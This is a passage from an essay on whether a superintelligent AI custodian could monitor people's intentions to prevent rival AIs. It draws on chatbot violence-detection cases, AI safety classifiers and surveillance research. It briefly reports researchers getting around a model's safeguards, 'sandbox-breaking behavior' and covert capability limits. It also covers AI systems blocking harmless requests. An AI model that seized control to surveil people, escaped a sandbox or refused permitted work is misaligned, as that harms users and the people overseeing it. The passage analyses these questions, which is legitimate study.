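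Inferring an intention depends on the traces it leaves. In *AI and Spying*, Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which records where someone went, whom she met and what she bought, from spying, which records what she talked about. Computers made surveillance easy years ago, but people still had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them. Schneier argues that AI removes this limit because it can summarise millions of conversations and search them for everyone who is plotting a crime, or everyone who plans to attend a protest.

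Many facts about people are easy to infer once somebody tries. A commenter on *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* recalls a university game in which students had to track down and pretend to kill one another. They learned a target's name at nine in the morning, worked out her subject from Facebook, looked up her timetable, and caught her leaving a lecture at ten. Another comment reports the journalist Kelsey Piper's finding that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 could reliably identify her as the author of unpublished writing.

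In both cases, the answer could be checked against existing records. The student's lecture was on a timetable, and Piper had published a great deal for the model to learn from. An intention that someone has never mentioned or acted on may leave no comparable record. A more intelligent monitor can infer more from the available evidence, but only what that evidence supports. For example, a person's heartbeat might show that a subject makes them nervous without showing why.

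Some intentions are also too vague to be clearly dangerous or harmless. Suppose the meteorologist tells a friend that she would help build a rival if the custodian ever became cruel. She may not know whether she means it. A monitor could describe her state of mind perfectly and still have to draw an arbitrary line to classify her.

Prediction may have a stricter limit. Suppose a thousand engineers resent the custodian, and each will try to build a rival only if a relative dies in one of its factories. Next year a machine part will crack and kill one engineer's brother. If nothing observable today shows which part will crack, the best possible monitor can only give each engineer a one-in-a-thousand chance of becoming dangerous. That forecast would be exactly right, but if the custodian restricted all thousand engineers because of it, 999 of them would be people who would never have done anything.

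More information could push this limit back, since the custodian might inspect the machine parts as well as the engineers. It could then repair the part instead of restricting anybody, which would be better for everyone. We don't know how far ahead such methods could predict. The meteorologist would recognise the problem from her own work, where small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until a detailed forecast several months ahead is useless. People's decisions may be more predictable than storms, because habits and loyalties last for years, or they may depend just as heavily on small accidents. Unlike storms, people can also change their plans when they hear a forecast about themselves.

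A 2025 shooting at Florida State University shows how evidence of intent can change as an attack approaches. Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter’s harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026) draws on a year of chat logs from the student accused of killing two people there. He has pleaded not guilty. He sent the chatbot more than 6,600 messages, and dozens of the conversations showed that he was lonely, aggrieved, suicidal and focused on extremist violence. On the morning of the shooting, he asked eight questions about firearms and eleven about mass shootings over nearly three hours. The attack began about three minutes after his final message.

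For most of that year, a monitor would have been predicting from signs that many harmless people also show. Evidence of a present intention was much stronger on the final morning, but a system that took a day to pass its alarms to a human reviewer would have been too late. We can't tell from the logs how unusual even that morning was, because they don't include the other people who asked similar questions and hurt no one.

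### When dangerous work looks like ordinary work

Bostrom says that a state's ability to intercept an attack depends partly on time and visibility, and both could favour a custodian looking for a rival AI. If building one required months of research and a long training run, the monitor would have many chances to detect the project. The last stages would also be fairly visible, because many chips would be drawing a great deal of electricity.

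The early stages are much harder to tell apart from harmless work.

| Step towards a rival AI | Harmless reasons to do the same thing | What might distinguish them |
|---|---|---|
| Studying linear algebra and optimisation | Engineering, economics, forecasting | Little except the person's purpose |
| Writing software that runs on many chips at once | Storm models, drug simulations | Purpose, and perhaps what colleagues write to each other |
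| Training a medium-sized model | Translation, medical research | The data and the tests the group runs |
| Training a very large, general-purpose system | Few, if the custodian forbids rivals | The act itself |

If a storm modeller and a plotter are equally likely to write a piece of code, reading it doesn't change the odds that its author is a plotter, however intelligent the monitor is. If a plotter is twice as likely to write it, odds of one in a million rise to two in a million. To learn more, the monitor has to look at the author's letters, friendships and grievances. The more a dangerous project resembles ordinary work, the further the monitor must go into people's private lives to distinguish the two.

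The custodian could instead wait until the stage in the last row of the table, when the monitor only has to recognise an act. This works only while training runs are slow enough for the custodian to step in.

Some dangerous work involves no dangerous intention. The meteorologist might discover a training method that lets anyone build a superintelligence at home while she is trying to improve her forecasts. Bostrom gives a biological example, in which a leading laboratory publishes a paper and a blogger looking for page views explains how anybody could use the result to cause mass destruction. Society might then have only hours or days to respond. A monitor that read intentions perfectly would clear both the meteorologist and the blogger. To catch such cases, the custodian would have to monitor people's discoveries as well as their intentions, and might have to suppress a discovery made by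 someone it knew to be innocent.

### What present-day monitors have shown

OpenAI's system for detecting planned violence in ChatGPT conversations is the nearest thing to a monitor of intentions in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag suspicious conversations, and trained staff then read them in context. OpenAI investigates the most worrying cases in more detail and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. It uses human reviewers partly because automated systems can detect a warning sign without fully capturing the person's intent. The company also notes that some dangers appear only as a pattern across a long conversation or several conversations.

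OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company did not break the number down by outcome and was still working on how to recognise warning signs reliably. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) adds that there is no baseline to compare the number with. OpenAI has promised a fuller report in early 2027.

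ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. Two hundred referrals would be about one for every 4.5 million users. Even if every referral was a mistake, the false alarm rate for the quarter would be well below one in a million.

A monitor can achieve that precision, which sounds like what a custodian would need, by reporting almost nobody. If one user in a million was planning serious violence, there would be 900 of them, and 200 referrals could cover at most 22%. The base rate is only an assumption, so the true share could be much higher or lower. The calculation also leaves out people whose conversations a reviewer read or whose accounts OpenAI closed, and the company hasn't said how many.

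ChatGPT can alert parents when a teenager discusses suicide or self-harm, but outside tests suggest that this related system misses many cases. Researchers from the nonprofit Common Sense Media posed as teenagers on more than a dozen new accounts and discussed these subjects for up to an hour at a time. Only a handful of alerts reached the parent accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI disputes the result and says most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replies in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics.

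A system that waits for weeks of evidence will raise fewer false alarms but will respond too late to some emergencies. The test, in which researchers pretended to be suicidal, measured whether certain words produced an alert. It can't measure how well the system infers intentions, because a perfect detector of intentions would have recognised that the researchers were acting and raised no alert.

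False alarms from other detection systems have already harmed people. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), the computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown recalls that automatic reporting of child abuse images caught parents who had photographed their own child in the bath. He expects more ChatGPT users to be wrongly flagged as OpenAI reports more users. He says any such system has to set a threshold for deciding whether a person is role-playing, describing a fantasy or serious.

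The number of alarms can also exceed what the police can investigate. LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that a YouTube executive told a British inquiry that reporting every piece of hate speech the site removes would be impractical and would leave the authorities "inundated". A hateful comment is easier to recognise than an intention to attack someone, and most people who post one will never attack anyone. The inquiry concerns a 2024 knife attack on a children's dance class in Southport. The attacker had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's counter-terrorism programme, and the inquiry's first phase found that he could and should have been stopped. The failure came after several people had noticed the danger.

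### Tumbler Ridge

A Canadian case shows the same gap between noticing and acting. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing scenes of gun violence. According to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, which cites the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. The company closed the account but didn't report it. On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

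OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and its reviewers decided that the account didn't show one. The company said the rule was strict because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting users raises privacy concerns (CityNews, *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*, 2026).

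In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice-president, wrote that the company had since made its reporting criteria more flexible, because someone may be about to commit violence without having told a chatbot the target, the method or the time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have reported the account under the new criteria. The software had already found the messages, so only the decision about what to do with them would have been different.

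A better detector could still have helped. Closing the attacker's first account interfered with her use of ChatGPT, but OpenAI did not recognise her when she opened a second. O'Leary disclosed that OpenAI found the second account only after the attacker's name became public. A custodian that watched everyone continuously would be much less likely to lose track of someone like this, and it could keep watching a doubtful case instead of having to decide at once.

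The public evidence doesn't show whether she already intended to attack people at the time of the June flag. If she did, the reviewers failed to infer it from what they read. If she formed the intention months later, they would have had to predict it. How much a more intelligent monitor could have done depends heavily on which of these happened.

Hindsight also makes the decision look easier than it was. Suppose OpenAI had closed a thousand accounts that year for similar messages, and only one of those users went on to attack someone. Reporting them all would have sent the police to 999 people who were not going to hurt anyone. That might still have been right, given how many lives were at stake, but we can't judge without the real number, which OpenAI hasn't published. No one knows whether a report would have prevented the attack, either. The police had already visited the family's home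 several times over mental health concerns, and the gaming platform Roblox had banned the attacker's account after finding a simulated mass shooting.

According to DW, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". In September 2026, the province and the local school board sued the company and Altman. Sharma (2026) notes in *B.C. sues OpenAI* that the claims are untested and that no court has applied the duty to warn at the centre of the case to an AI company.

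With a superhumanly precise monitor, the reviewers could have estimated much more accurately how likely she was to kill someone, but they would still have had to decide how likely an attack must be before the police visit someone's home. A custodian would face the same choice whenever its monitor's result was less than certain, and it would decide by weighing how much it cared about not being overthrown against how much it cared about the person under suspicion.

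### From today's monitors to a superhuman one

The failures of 2025 and 2026 are weak evidence that a superhuman monitor would fail too. OpenAI's system sees only what people type into one product, and its staff work under privacy rules. A custodian could combine conversations with purchases, movements and computer code, and compare what someone writes with everything they wrote before. This would make it much easier to distinguish a novelist from someone planning real harm.

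AI systems are also improving quickly at related tasks. Digital Trends reports that OpenAI found its newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. This measures how well a chatbot replies to someone, which is a different skill from predicting what that person will do, and a failure rate of about 1% is still about ten thousand times as high as one in a million. But Schneier is right that human listeners also miss things and make mistakes, and that they don't improve nearly this fast.

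Determined people adapt once they know they are being monitored, so a monitor's error rates on ordinary users would be weak evidence of how many serious plotters it missed.

Even a superintelligence would have trouble measuring those error rates. It can check whether it recognised a training run correctly by inspecting the machine, and it can sometimes confirm an inferred intention by finding a written plan. But if the custodian stops the meteorologist because the monitor predicts that she will turn against it next year, nobody will learn whether the prediction was right. The custodian could test the monitor by leaving some flagged people free and watching what they did, but if one of them might build a rival AI, the custodian would have a strong reason never to run the test.

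## Whether better detection has led to narrower rules

A custodian that never tested its monitor would have little reason to relax its rules. Human authorities can usually test their detectors, so their record gives some idea of what happens when detection improves. Better technology has helped airports, blood banks, courts and AI companies replace broad rules with narrower ones, but at very different speeds. Some authorities have also used it to control people they would otherwise have left alone.

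### Airport liquids

In 2006, police foiled a plot to attack transatlantic flights with liquid explosives. According to Far & Wide's *You Can Now Leave Liquids Up to Two Liters in Your Bags*, airport scanners at the time produced only two-dimensional X-ray images, which made it hard to tell a dangerous liquid from a harmless one. Governments therefore limited every passenger's liquids to containers of up to 100 ml. Nearly everyone affected was carrying harmless liquids such as shampoo or water.

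Computed tomography (CT) scanners build a three-dimensional image and can check liquids inside a closed bag. In 2022, the UK government announced that all major airports would have to install them by June 2024 (National Geographic). London City Airport had them in 2023 and raised its liquid limit to two litres, but it went back to 100 ml in June 2024 (Shortlist's *Heathrow Airport now lets you take your big shampoo*). The UK's transport department had decided that the equipment needed further improvement. The European Union restored its own limit that September, which the European Commission said was "not in response to any new threat" but addressed a temporary technical issue (Passenger Terminal Today).

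Officials brought back the old limit because they had become less sure of the scanners, not because passengers had become more dangerous. The limit applied to everyone because that doubt affected every bag a scanner had cleared.

In July 2025, the EU lifted the limit again at airports with recertified scanners from one manufacturer, Smiths Detection. ACI EUROPE, the airports' trade association, welcomed the decision as overdue in *Europe's airports issue stark warning* (2025). Airports that already owned those scanners had enforced the limit for almost eleven months, although the scanners were meant to make it unnecessary.

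Heathrow dropped the 100 ml limit on liquids on 23 January 2026, according to Deep Arrival, after spending about £1 billion on new scanners. American checkpoints still had the limit then. Baker, in *The UK's airport liquid rules for 2026*, reports that passengers at every UK airport could by then leave liquids in their bags, but only some airports had dropped the 100 ml limit. The rules vary partly because the new scanners are on average eight times as expensive as conventional ones, and Travel Tomorrow notes that EU airports don't have to buy them.

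### Blood donation

In 1983, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) responded to AIDS with a lifetime ban on blood donations from men who had sex with men (Gay City News' *FDA finalizes new gay blood donation policy*). There was no blood test for HIV yet, so the ban applied to a whole high-risk group, including many uninfected men.

The first HIV antibody test arrived in 1985. By the early 2000s, American blood banks were also testing for the virus's genetic material, which reduced the time an infection could go undetected to roughly ten days. But the FDA kept its lifetime ban on blood donation by men who had had sex with men until 2015, when it began to accept those who had not done so for 12 months. It cut the waiting period to three months in 2020, when the pandemic had left blood banks short of donors.

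The UK replaced its own three-month rule with individual risk questions in 2021, and the United States followed in May 2023. In *FDA Finalizes Move to Recommend Individual Risk Assessment* (2023), the FDA cited the UK and Canada as precedents. Every American donor now answers the same questions. Under the rules in *FDA Finalizes Individual Risk Assessment for Blood Donor Eligibility*, people must wait to donate if, in the past three months, they have had anal sex and have also had either a new partner or more than one partner.

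These questions match the risk more closely, but they don't loosen the rule for everyone. A gay man in a long monogamous relationship can now donate, while a woman who has recently had anal sex with a new boyfriend has to wait three months, even though the old questions about gay and bisexual men might not have excluded her. That wait still leaves a wide safety margin, because it is about nine times as long as the ten days in which the tests can miss an infection.

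Better testing made the change possible. Blood banks test each donation, so the donor questions only have to exclude people infected too recently for the tests to detect the infection. But testing can't explain why the change came in 2023 and not fifteen years earlier. Gay rights groups and the American Medical Association had opposed the three-month rule, according to CBS News' *FDA eases blood donation policy regarding gay and bisexual men*, and the blood banks' own association, AABB, says it led efforts to assess donors individually. The FDA credited its review of the available science, in guidance quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA final guidance relaxes criteria for blood donors* (2023). Both explanations can be true, because an agency needs evidence to change a rule and may not look for it until somebody complains. Nobody can say how much each contributed, but the dates suggest the tests alone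 would not have been enough.

### Electronic tags in place of prison

An electronic tag, worn on the ankle or wrist, shows officials whether the wearer is keeping to conditions such as staying at home. With a tag, a court can release someone it would otherwise have locked up, and step in only if they break the conditions.

The best evidence on whether this is safe comes from Argentina. In *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring*, Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2013) studied people in the province of Buenos Aires, most of them awaiting trial, for whom the alternative to an electronic tag was prison. In their 2009 working paper, 22% of former prisoners reoffended, compared with 13% of people who had worn a tag.

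That comparison could be misleading, because judges might have given tags to the people least likely to reoffend. The study avoids this problem by using the lottery that the province held to assign judges' duty days. Anyone the police detained went before the judge on duty that day. Some judges often allowed tags and others never did, so chance partly decided who got one.

Suppose 1,000 detainees go to lenient judges, who tag 200 of them, and another 1,000 go to strict judges, who tag nobody. Police later rearrest 194 people from the first group and 220 from the second. Because the judges were assigned at random, the two groups should have been about equally dangerous. The 26 fewer rearrests are then due to the 200 tags, a reduction of 13 percentage points per person tagged. The study applied the same reasoning to real data and found a reduction of 11 to 16 points, about half the usual rearrest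 rate.

Tags did better than Argentine prisons, which human rights organisations have often condemned as cruel, but the result doesn't show that tags prevent more crime than leaving people alone. The strict judges also went on sending everyone to prison, even though a better option was available.

According to the Inter-American Development Bank's *Electronic Monitoring Program in the Province of Buenos Aires*, the programme eventually expanded to cover people awaiting a final sentence for any type of crime, including rape and murder.

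American authorities have often used the same device to restrict people more rather than less. Di Tella and Schargrodsky describe "net widening", in which officials tag former prisoners who would otherwise have had lighter supervision, such as ordinary parole. In Georgia, officials tagged violent offenders whom they would otherwise have released without tags. A study found that these people reoffended about as often as violent offenders who weren't tagged on release. That might mean the tags had no effect, or that officials had picked the more dangerous people and the tags lowered their reoffending to the average.

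Net widening is easy to explain if tags are cheaper than prison. Suppose a county spends $1 million a year to imprison 20 people at $50,000 each, and can then buy tags at $5,000 a year. If it moves all 20 prisoners onto tags, it saves $900,000 a year and all 20 are freer. If it spends the savings on more tags, it can monitor 200 people, 180 of whom it would previously have left alone. Whether total restriction rises or falls then depends on how restrictive a tag is compared with a cell. If a tag is a tenth as restrictive, the total stays the same but is spread across 200 people instead of 20.

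Because electronic tagging is milder than prison, the threshold for using it is lower, and authorities can also tag people whom nobody would have considered imprisoning. By 2010, more than 500,000 people in the United States and Europe had worn a tag, and the devices were getting cheaper.

### Access to AI models in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a group of organisations that defend computer systems or maintain critical software. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public until safeguards against misuse were in place. By early June, the group had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

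On 9 June, the company released a successor in two versions built on the same model. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, and everybody else got Fable 5, which uses smaller AI systems called classifiers to check each request. When a classifier detects a risky subject, a weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic said happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In two months, the company had replaced a ban on using the whole model with a restriction on certain subjects.

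The new restriction was still broad, particularly in biology, where Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company did this because misuse could be catastrophic and because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone. In August, the company retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, and the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

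Cybersecurity restrictions narrowed too. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60% fewer interventions per session than with Fable 5, and Fable 5.2, released in November, cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60% (Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026)). If the two figures are comparable, every 100 interventions under Fable 5 became 40 and then 16. Better detection accounts for only part of this, because Fable 5.1 also began to let users look for software vulnerabilities, which earlier rules had restricted. Despite better detection, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, according to its technical documentation.

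Some requests remain blocked because they look the same whoever sends them. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a poisoner might ask for help with similar work. Even a perfect reading of the request wouldn't distinguish the scientist from the poisoner, so Anthropic checks who is asking. Organisations can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser safeguards for cybersecurity and biomedical research. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable's strong safeguards allow the company to offer it to all users. OpenAI also gives only vetted partners unrestricted access to its cybersecurity models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

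The wider access came with more observation. From June, Anthropic kept all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. After customers complained, Anthropic designed a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, and let eligible customers use the models with no retention until the system was ready.

A targeted restriction can become a blanket one when the company can't tell whom it covers. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access until 1 July. It objected in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that other public models could find the same flaws. It also trained a new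 classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier flags harmless coding requests more often.

The Chinese company Moonshot took a different approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test to 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. This limits every user, including people who would have used the skill to protect their own systems. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* quotes the company as aiming not to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Open weights are files that anyone can download and run. Once they are released, the developer can't easily monitor what people do with them, and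 users can remove any filters, as The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* points out. Vetting users would then be useless, so Moonshot had to limit the model itself.

Anthropic could adopt a narrower rule on hacking because it runs its models on computers where it can keep checking requests. But it didn't rely on that ability for every danger. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with hidden limits on its use for AI research, and that the company withdrew the policy a day later after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". With version 5.2, it openly restricted some of these abilities during training, including writing faster code for AI chips and improving the design of language models, saying they could accelerate AI development. Since Fable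 and Mythos are the same model, vetted users have the same limits as everyone else.

### How long the broad rules lasted

The broad rules outlasted better detectors by anything from almost no time to decades.

| Broad rule | How long it outlasted the better detector | Who bore the cost | What they could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ml limit on liquids | Months at some airports that already had the scanners | Passengers, and airports with slow queues | Complain, lobby, sometimes use another airport |
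| US lifetime ban on gay and bisexual donors | About 30 years after the first HIV test | The men excluded, and patients who needed blood | Campaign and vote |
| Prison before trial in Buenos Aires | Indefinitely, before judges who never used tags | Detainees and their families | Very little, unless a lenient judge was on duty |
| Fable 5's block on most biology questions | Almost no time once the new classifier was ready | Biologists, doctors and curious users | Complain or switch to another company's model |

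Anthropic narrowed its rule fastest, and it had a commercial reason to do so. It loses money when Fable refuses harmless questions, because those users may take their next question to a competitor. The FDA lost nothing comparable when it turned away a healthy blood donor. Its 2020 change fits this pattern, because the shortage meant that each refusal hurt the health system as well as the donor.

These cases can't establish that pressure was the cause, since they differ in other ways. A company can replace a classifier overnight, while an airport has to buy and install heavy machines. A mistake in screening blood can infect a patient, while a classifier's mistake may only let through a question that other models would answer anyway. The cases probably also overstate how often better detection leads to narrower rules, because people notice when an authority relaxes a rule but don't hear about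 rules that nobody reconsiders after a new detector appears.

### Without customers, voters or courts

An indifferent custodian would face none of this pressure. The meteorologist couldn't take her storm model to another custodian, vote this one out or hope for a lenient judge. Her complaint would matter only if the custodian needed her work or cared about her.

A custodian that cared even slightly about people's freedom might relax its rules far sooner than the FDA did. Much of the delay in human cases came from procurement, certification and officials who would be blamed for a bombing but not for confiscating a million water bottles. A custodian could install a better monitor everywhere within days, and it would have no career to protect. But it would have more to lose than an official, because a mistake could end its rule.

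The record also gives two reasons to doubt that a custodian's rules would stay narrow. European authorities brought back the liquids limit as soon as they doubted the scanners, and the limit was lifted again only because airports and governments wanted the scanners to work. A custodian that lost confidence in its monitor could restore a ban on computing and never review it. It might also do what American officials did with tags. Once watching a person took almost no resources, it could put light restrictions on millions of people it would previously have considered too harmless to restrict.

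The development of more powerful AI is the danger closest to the one a custodian fears, and Anthropic's limits on it were among the company's least selective in 2026. Anthropic could monitor requests and vet users, and it had customers to please, but it still withheld some abilities from everyone. The meteorologist might want help of the kind it withheld, because faster code for AI chips would also speed up her storm model.

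## What happens to people who are watched and left alone

Suppose the custodian gives the meteorologist the faster code and lets her run her storm model for life, but still reads her letters. Philosophers disagree about whether the reading harms her. Their disagreement is partly factual, because researchers should be able to measure whether observation makes people anxious or timid even when it has no other consequences.

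Observers usually have some power over the people they watch, which makes the effect of being watched hard to isolate. A cashier who feels tense under a camera may dislike the camera, or may fear that her manager will use the recording to fire her. To separate these causes, researchers would need an observer who never acts on what it sees and participants who believe this. A few studies come close, but they are small or short. The large studies are mostly of monitoring by employers and governments.

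### Living with cameras at home

The closest precedent so far for the custodian's world is a study of ten homes in Finland. For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues installed video cameras with microphones and logged the residents' use of computers, smartphones, televisions and customer cards. Twelve people took part, most of them in their twenties and half of them students, according to CNN. They filled in monthly questionnaires and gave interviews after six and twelve months. The researchers had no rules to enforce, so this was close to observation without interference.

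The surveillance caused annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger in eleven of the twelve participants, according to the research institute's summary, *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012). They particularly disliked the cameras recording them naked or having sex, and they missed being able to be alone at home. The researchers were surprised that computer logging was as disturbing as the cameras. On a standardised scale, the surveillance had no effect comparable in severity to depression or alcoholism, but one household dropped out after six months, saying the loss of privacy had become unbearable.

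The participants' worries levelled off after about three months, and CNN reports that ten of the twelve said they had got used to the lack of privacy. But they had volunteered through an internet advertisement, and people who hate the idea of cameras at home are unlikely to have answered it. Even if the twelve had been chosen at random, the true share of people who would get used to it could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly everyone.

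All but one of the participants changed their behaviour to control what the system could record. Some hid activities from the sensors or gave them up, and some went to internet cafés to search the web. Oulasvirta said that these adjustments made the home "fragile", because any unexpected social event could upset the new routines. The researchers think the adjustments explain why the worries levelled off. If so, people got used to the cameras partly by letting them record less. If a monitor covered the whole world, the meteorologist would have nowhere unmonitored to go, and she couldn't drop out after six months.

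In another respect, the Finnish participants had more to fear than she would. One of their gravest concerns was who might see the recordings. They imagined someone editing the footage to misrepresent them, or showing it to their friends, their employers or the authorities. The researchers found that they could reduce the perceived threat just by telling people who was observing and why. A custodian that showed the recordings to nobody, and that people trusted not to, could remove much of this fear, but people still wouldn't feel alone in the bath.

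### Noticing faces sooner

*Big brother* (Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert, 2024) looked for an effect of being watched that people can't easily control or report. It randomly assigned 54 students to do a visual task either alone in a booth or in front of several cameras. Students in the camera group first saw the live feed in the next room. Nobody faced a penalty for anything the cameras recorded.

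The task shows each eye a different picture. One eye sees a flickering coloured pattern, which for a few seconds stops the student from noticing a face shown to the other eye. As soon as any part of the face becomes visible, the student presses a key to indicate which side it is on. A shorter delay suggests that the brain gave the face higher priority before the student was aware of it.

Students on camera took an average of 2.87 seconds to notice a face looking straight at them, compared with 3.65 seconds for students who weren't. For faces looking away, the times were 3.16 and 3.93 seconds. Yet the cameras didn't change the students' reported anxiety. Nearly all the students on camera described the feeling of being watched as mild, and none thought it had affected their performance. If the result is right, asking people whether surveillance bothers them may miss some of its effects.

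Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent, however. Its summary says that 24 students were on camera and 30 were not, its methods section says the reverse, and its statistical tests imply 25 and 21. The paper also says the analysis left out anyone who scored above 39 for general anxiety, but it reports an average of 47.9 for both groups. These could be slips in the write-up, but it would be unwise to rely heavily on the experiment until somebody repeats it.

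The claim that cameras affect only the perception of faces is also weaker than it looks. When 42 other students did the task with striped patterns, the cameras made no significant difference. But the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.88 seconds in one direction to 0.98 in the other, a range that includes effects as large as the one for faces. Better evidence for the claim is that students on camera noticed faces sooner than patterns, while the others noticed both at about the same speed.

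Noticing a face sooner isn't obviously harmful. In Scientific American's *How Being Watched Changes How You Think*, Seymour describes it as a survival mechanism going into overdrive, which strains the brain. The students' anxiety scores don't support that. Other experiments in the article found clearer harm. People did worse on a memory task when they saw pictures of faces looking at them than when the faces looked away. The psychologist Clara Colombatto found a similar effect with pictures of mouths turned towards the viewer, and thinks it comes from being the object of somebody's attention. If so, the effect of an AI observer might depend on whether people thought it had a mind.

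### Pictures of eyes

Some experiments have tested whether people behave differently in front of a picture of eyes, which can't punish them. In 2006, Melissa Bateson and colleagues put a picture of either eyes or flowers above an honesty box in a university coffee room. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. Many similar experiments followed, with mixed results. In 2017, Stefanie Northover and colleagues combined the results of many studies in two meta-analyses and found that such pictures did not make people more generous.

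The evidence on bad behaviour is more favourable. Seymour and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis in which eyes or eye-like images reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%, while cameras reduced it by 16%. It would be strange if a drawing deterred people more than a device that can identify them, and the gap may instead be due to differences in the places and misdeeds studied.

Anyone who thinks for a moment knows a poster can't see, so these experiments test a brief reaction rather than a belief about who is watching. They give little reason to expect that decades of harmless observation would make the meteorologist kinder or more timid.

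### Monitoring at work

Research on employees is much more extensive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.19 with stress, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation with overall performance was 0.05, which could easily be due to chance. A larger meta-analysis by Ravid, Tomczak and colleagues (2022), with 94 samples and 23,461 people, also linked monitoring to more stress and found no evidence that it improved performance.

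Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, got a similar result from 70 samples, though the correlation with stress was smaller, at 0.11. Monitored employees were also slightly less satisfied with their jobs (a correlation of −0.10) and engaged in slightly more of the misconduct that employers often install monitoring to prevent, such as deliberately working slowly or wasting company resources.

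These effects are small. If monitoring made no difference, a randomly chosen monitored worker would be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored worker 50% of the time. A correlation of 0.19 raises that to roughly 61%, and a correlation of 0.11 raises it to roughly 56%.

An average can also hide opposite effects. In a data-entry experiment by Aiello and Kolb (1995), in *Electronic Performance Monitoring and Social Context*, monitoring made highly skilled people faster and less skilled people slower. Participants who weren't monitored or who worked in close-knit groups were the least stressed. In two field studies in *The Invisible Eye*, employees assessed at shorter intervals handled calls better, which suggests that monitoring can help in some jobs.

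Nearly all of this research concerns observers who can reward or punish. Siegel and colleagues found signs that performance targets and feedback worsen the effects of monitoring on workers, which suggests that some of the stress comes from what employers do with the data. That may not be the whole explanation, because Ravid and colleagues found that monitoring with no declared purpose had a correlation with stress of 0.19, the same as monitoring in general.

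That figure comes from only six samples with 783 people. An unexplained observer also differs from a harmless one, because a worker who doesn't know why the company is recording her may imagine the worst. The custodian could at least tell the meteorologist what it was looking for.

The meta-analyses also provide little evidence about whether stress fades with time. Some of the experiments were short. In one that Siegel and colleagues describe, students spent five minutes putting wooden pegs into a box. Siegel and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies probably understate the effects of monitoring in real workplaces. Employees are watched for longer than students in a laboratory, but they also have a real boss, so either could explain the difference.

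### Observers who might punish

Snowden's disclosures about government surveillance reached millions of people at once in June 2013. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared views of 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism before and after that month. Views dropped immediately, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Alex Marthews and the economist Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in the United States and 40 of its largest trading partners, and found that searches fell most for terms that raters considered sensitive both personally and to the government.

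Reading an encyclopedia is lawful, and the government left almost all of these readers alone. Both studies are therefore good evidence of a chilling effect, in which people give up lawful activity because they are being watched or think they are. But a reader in 2013 had no way to know which searches might put her on a list, so the studies can't show how people would behave if they were sure that reading was safe.

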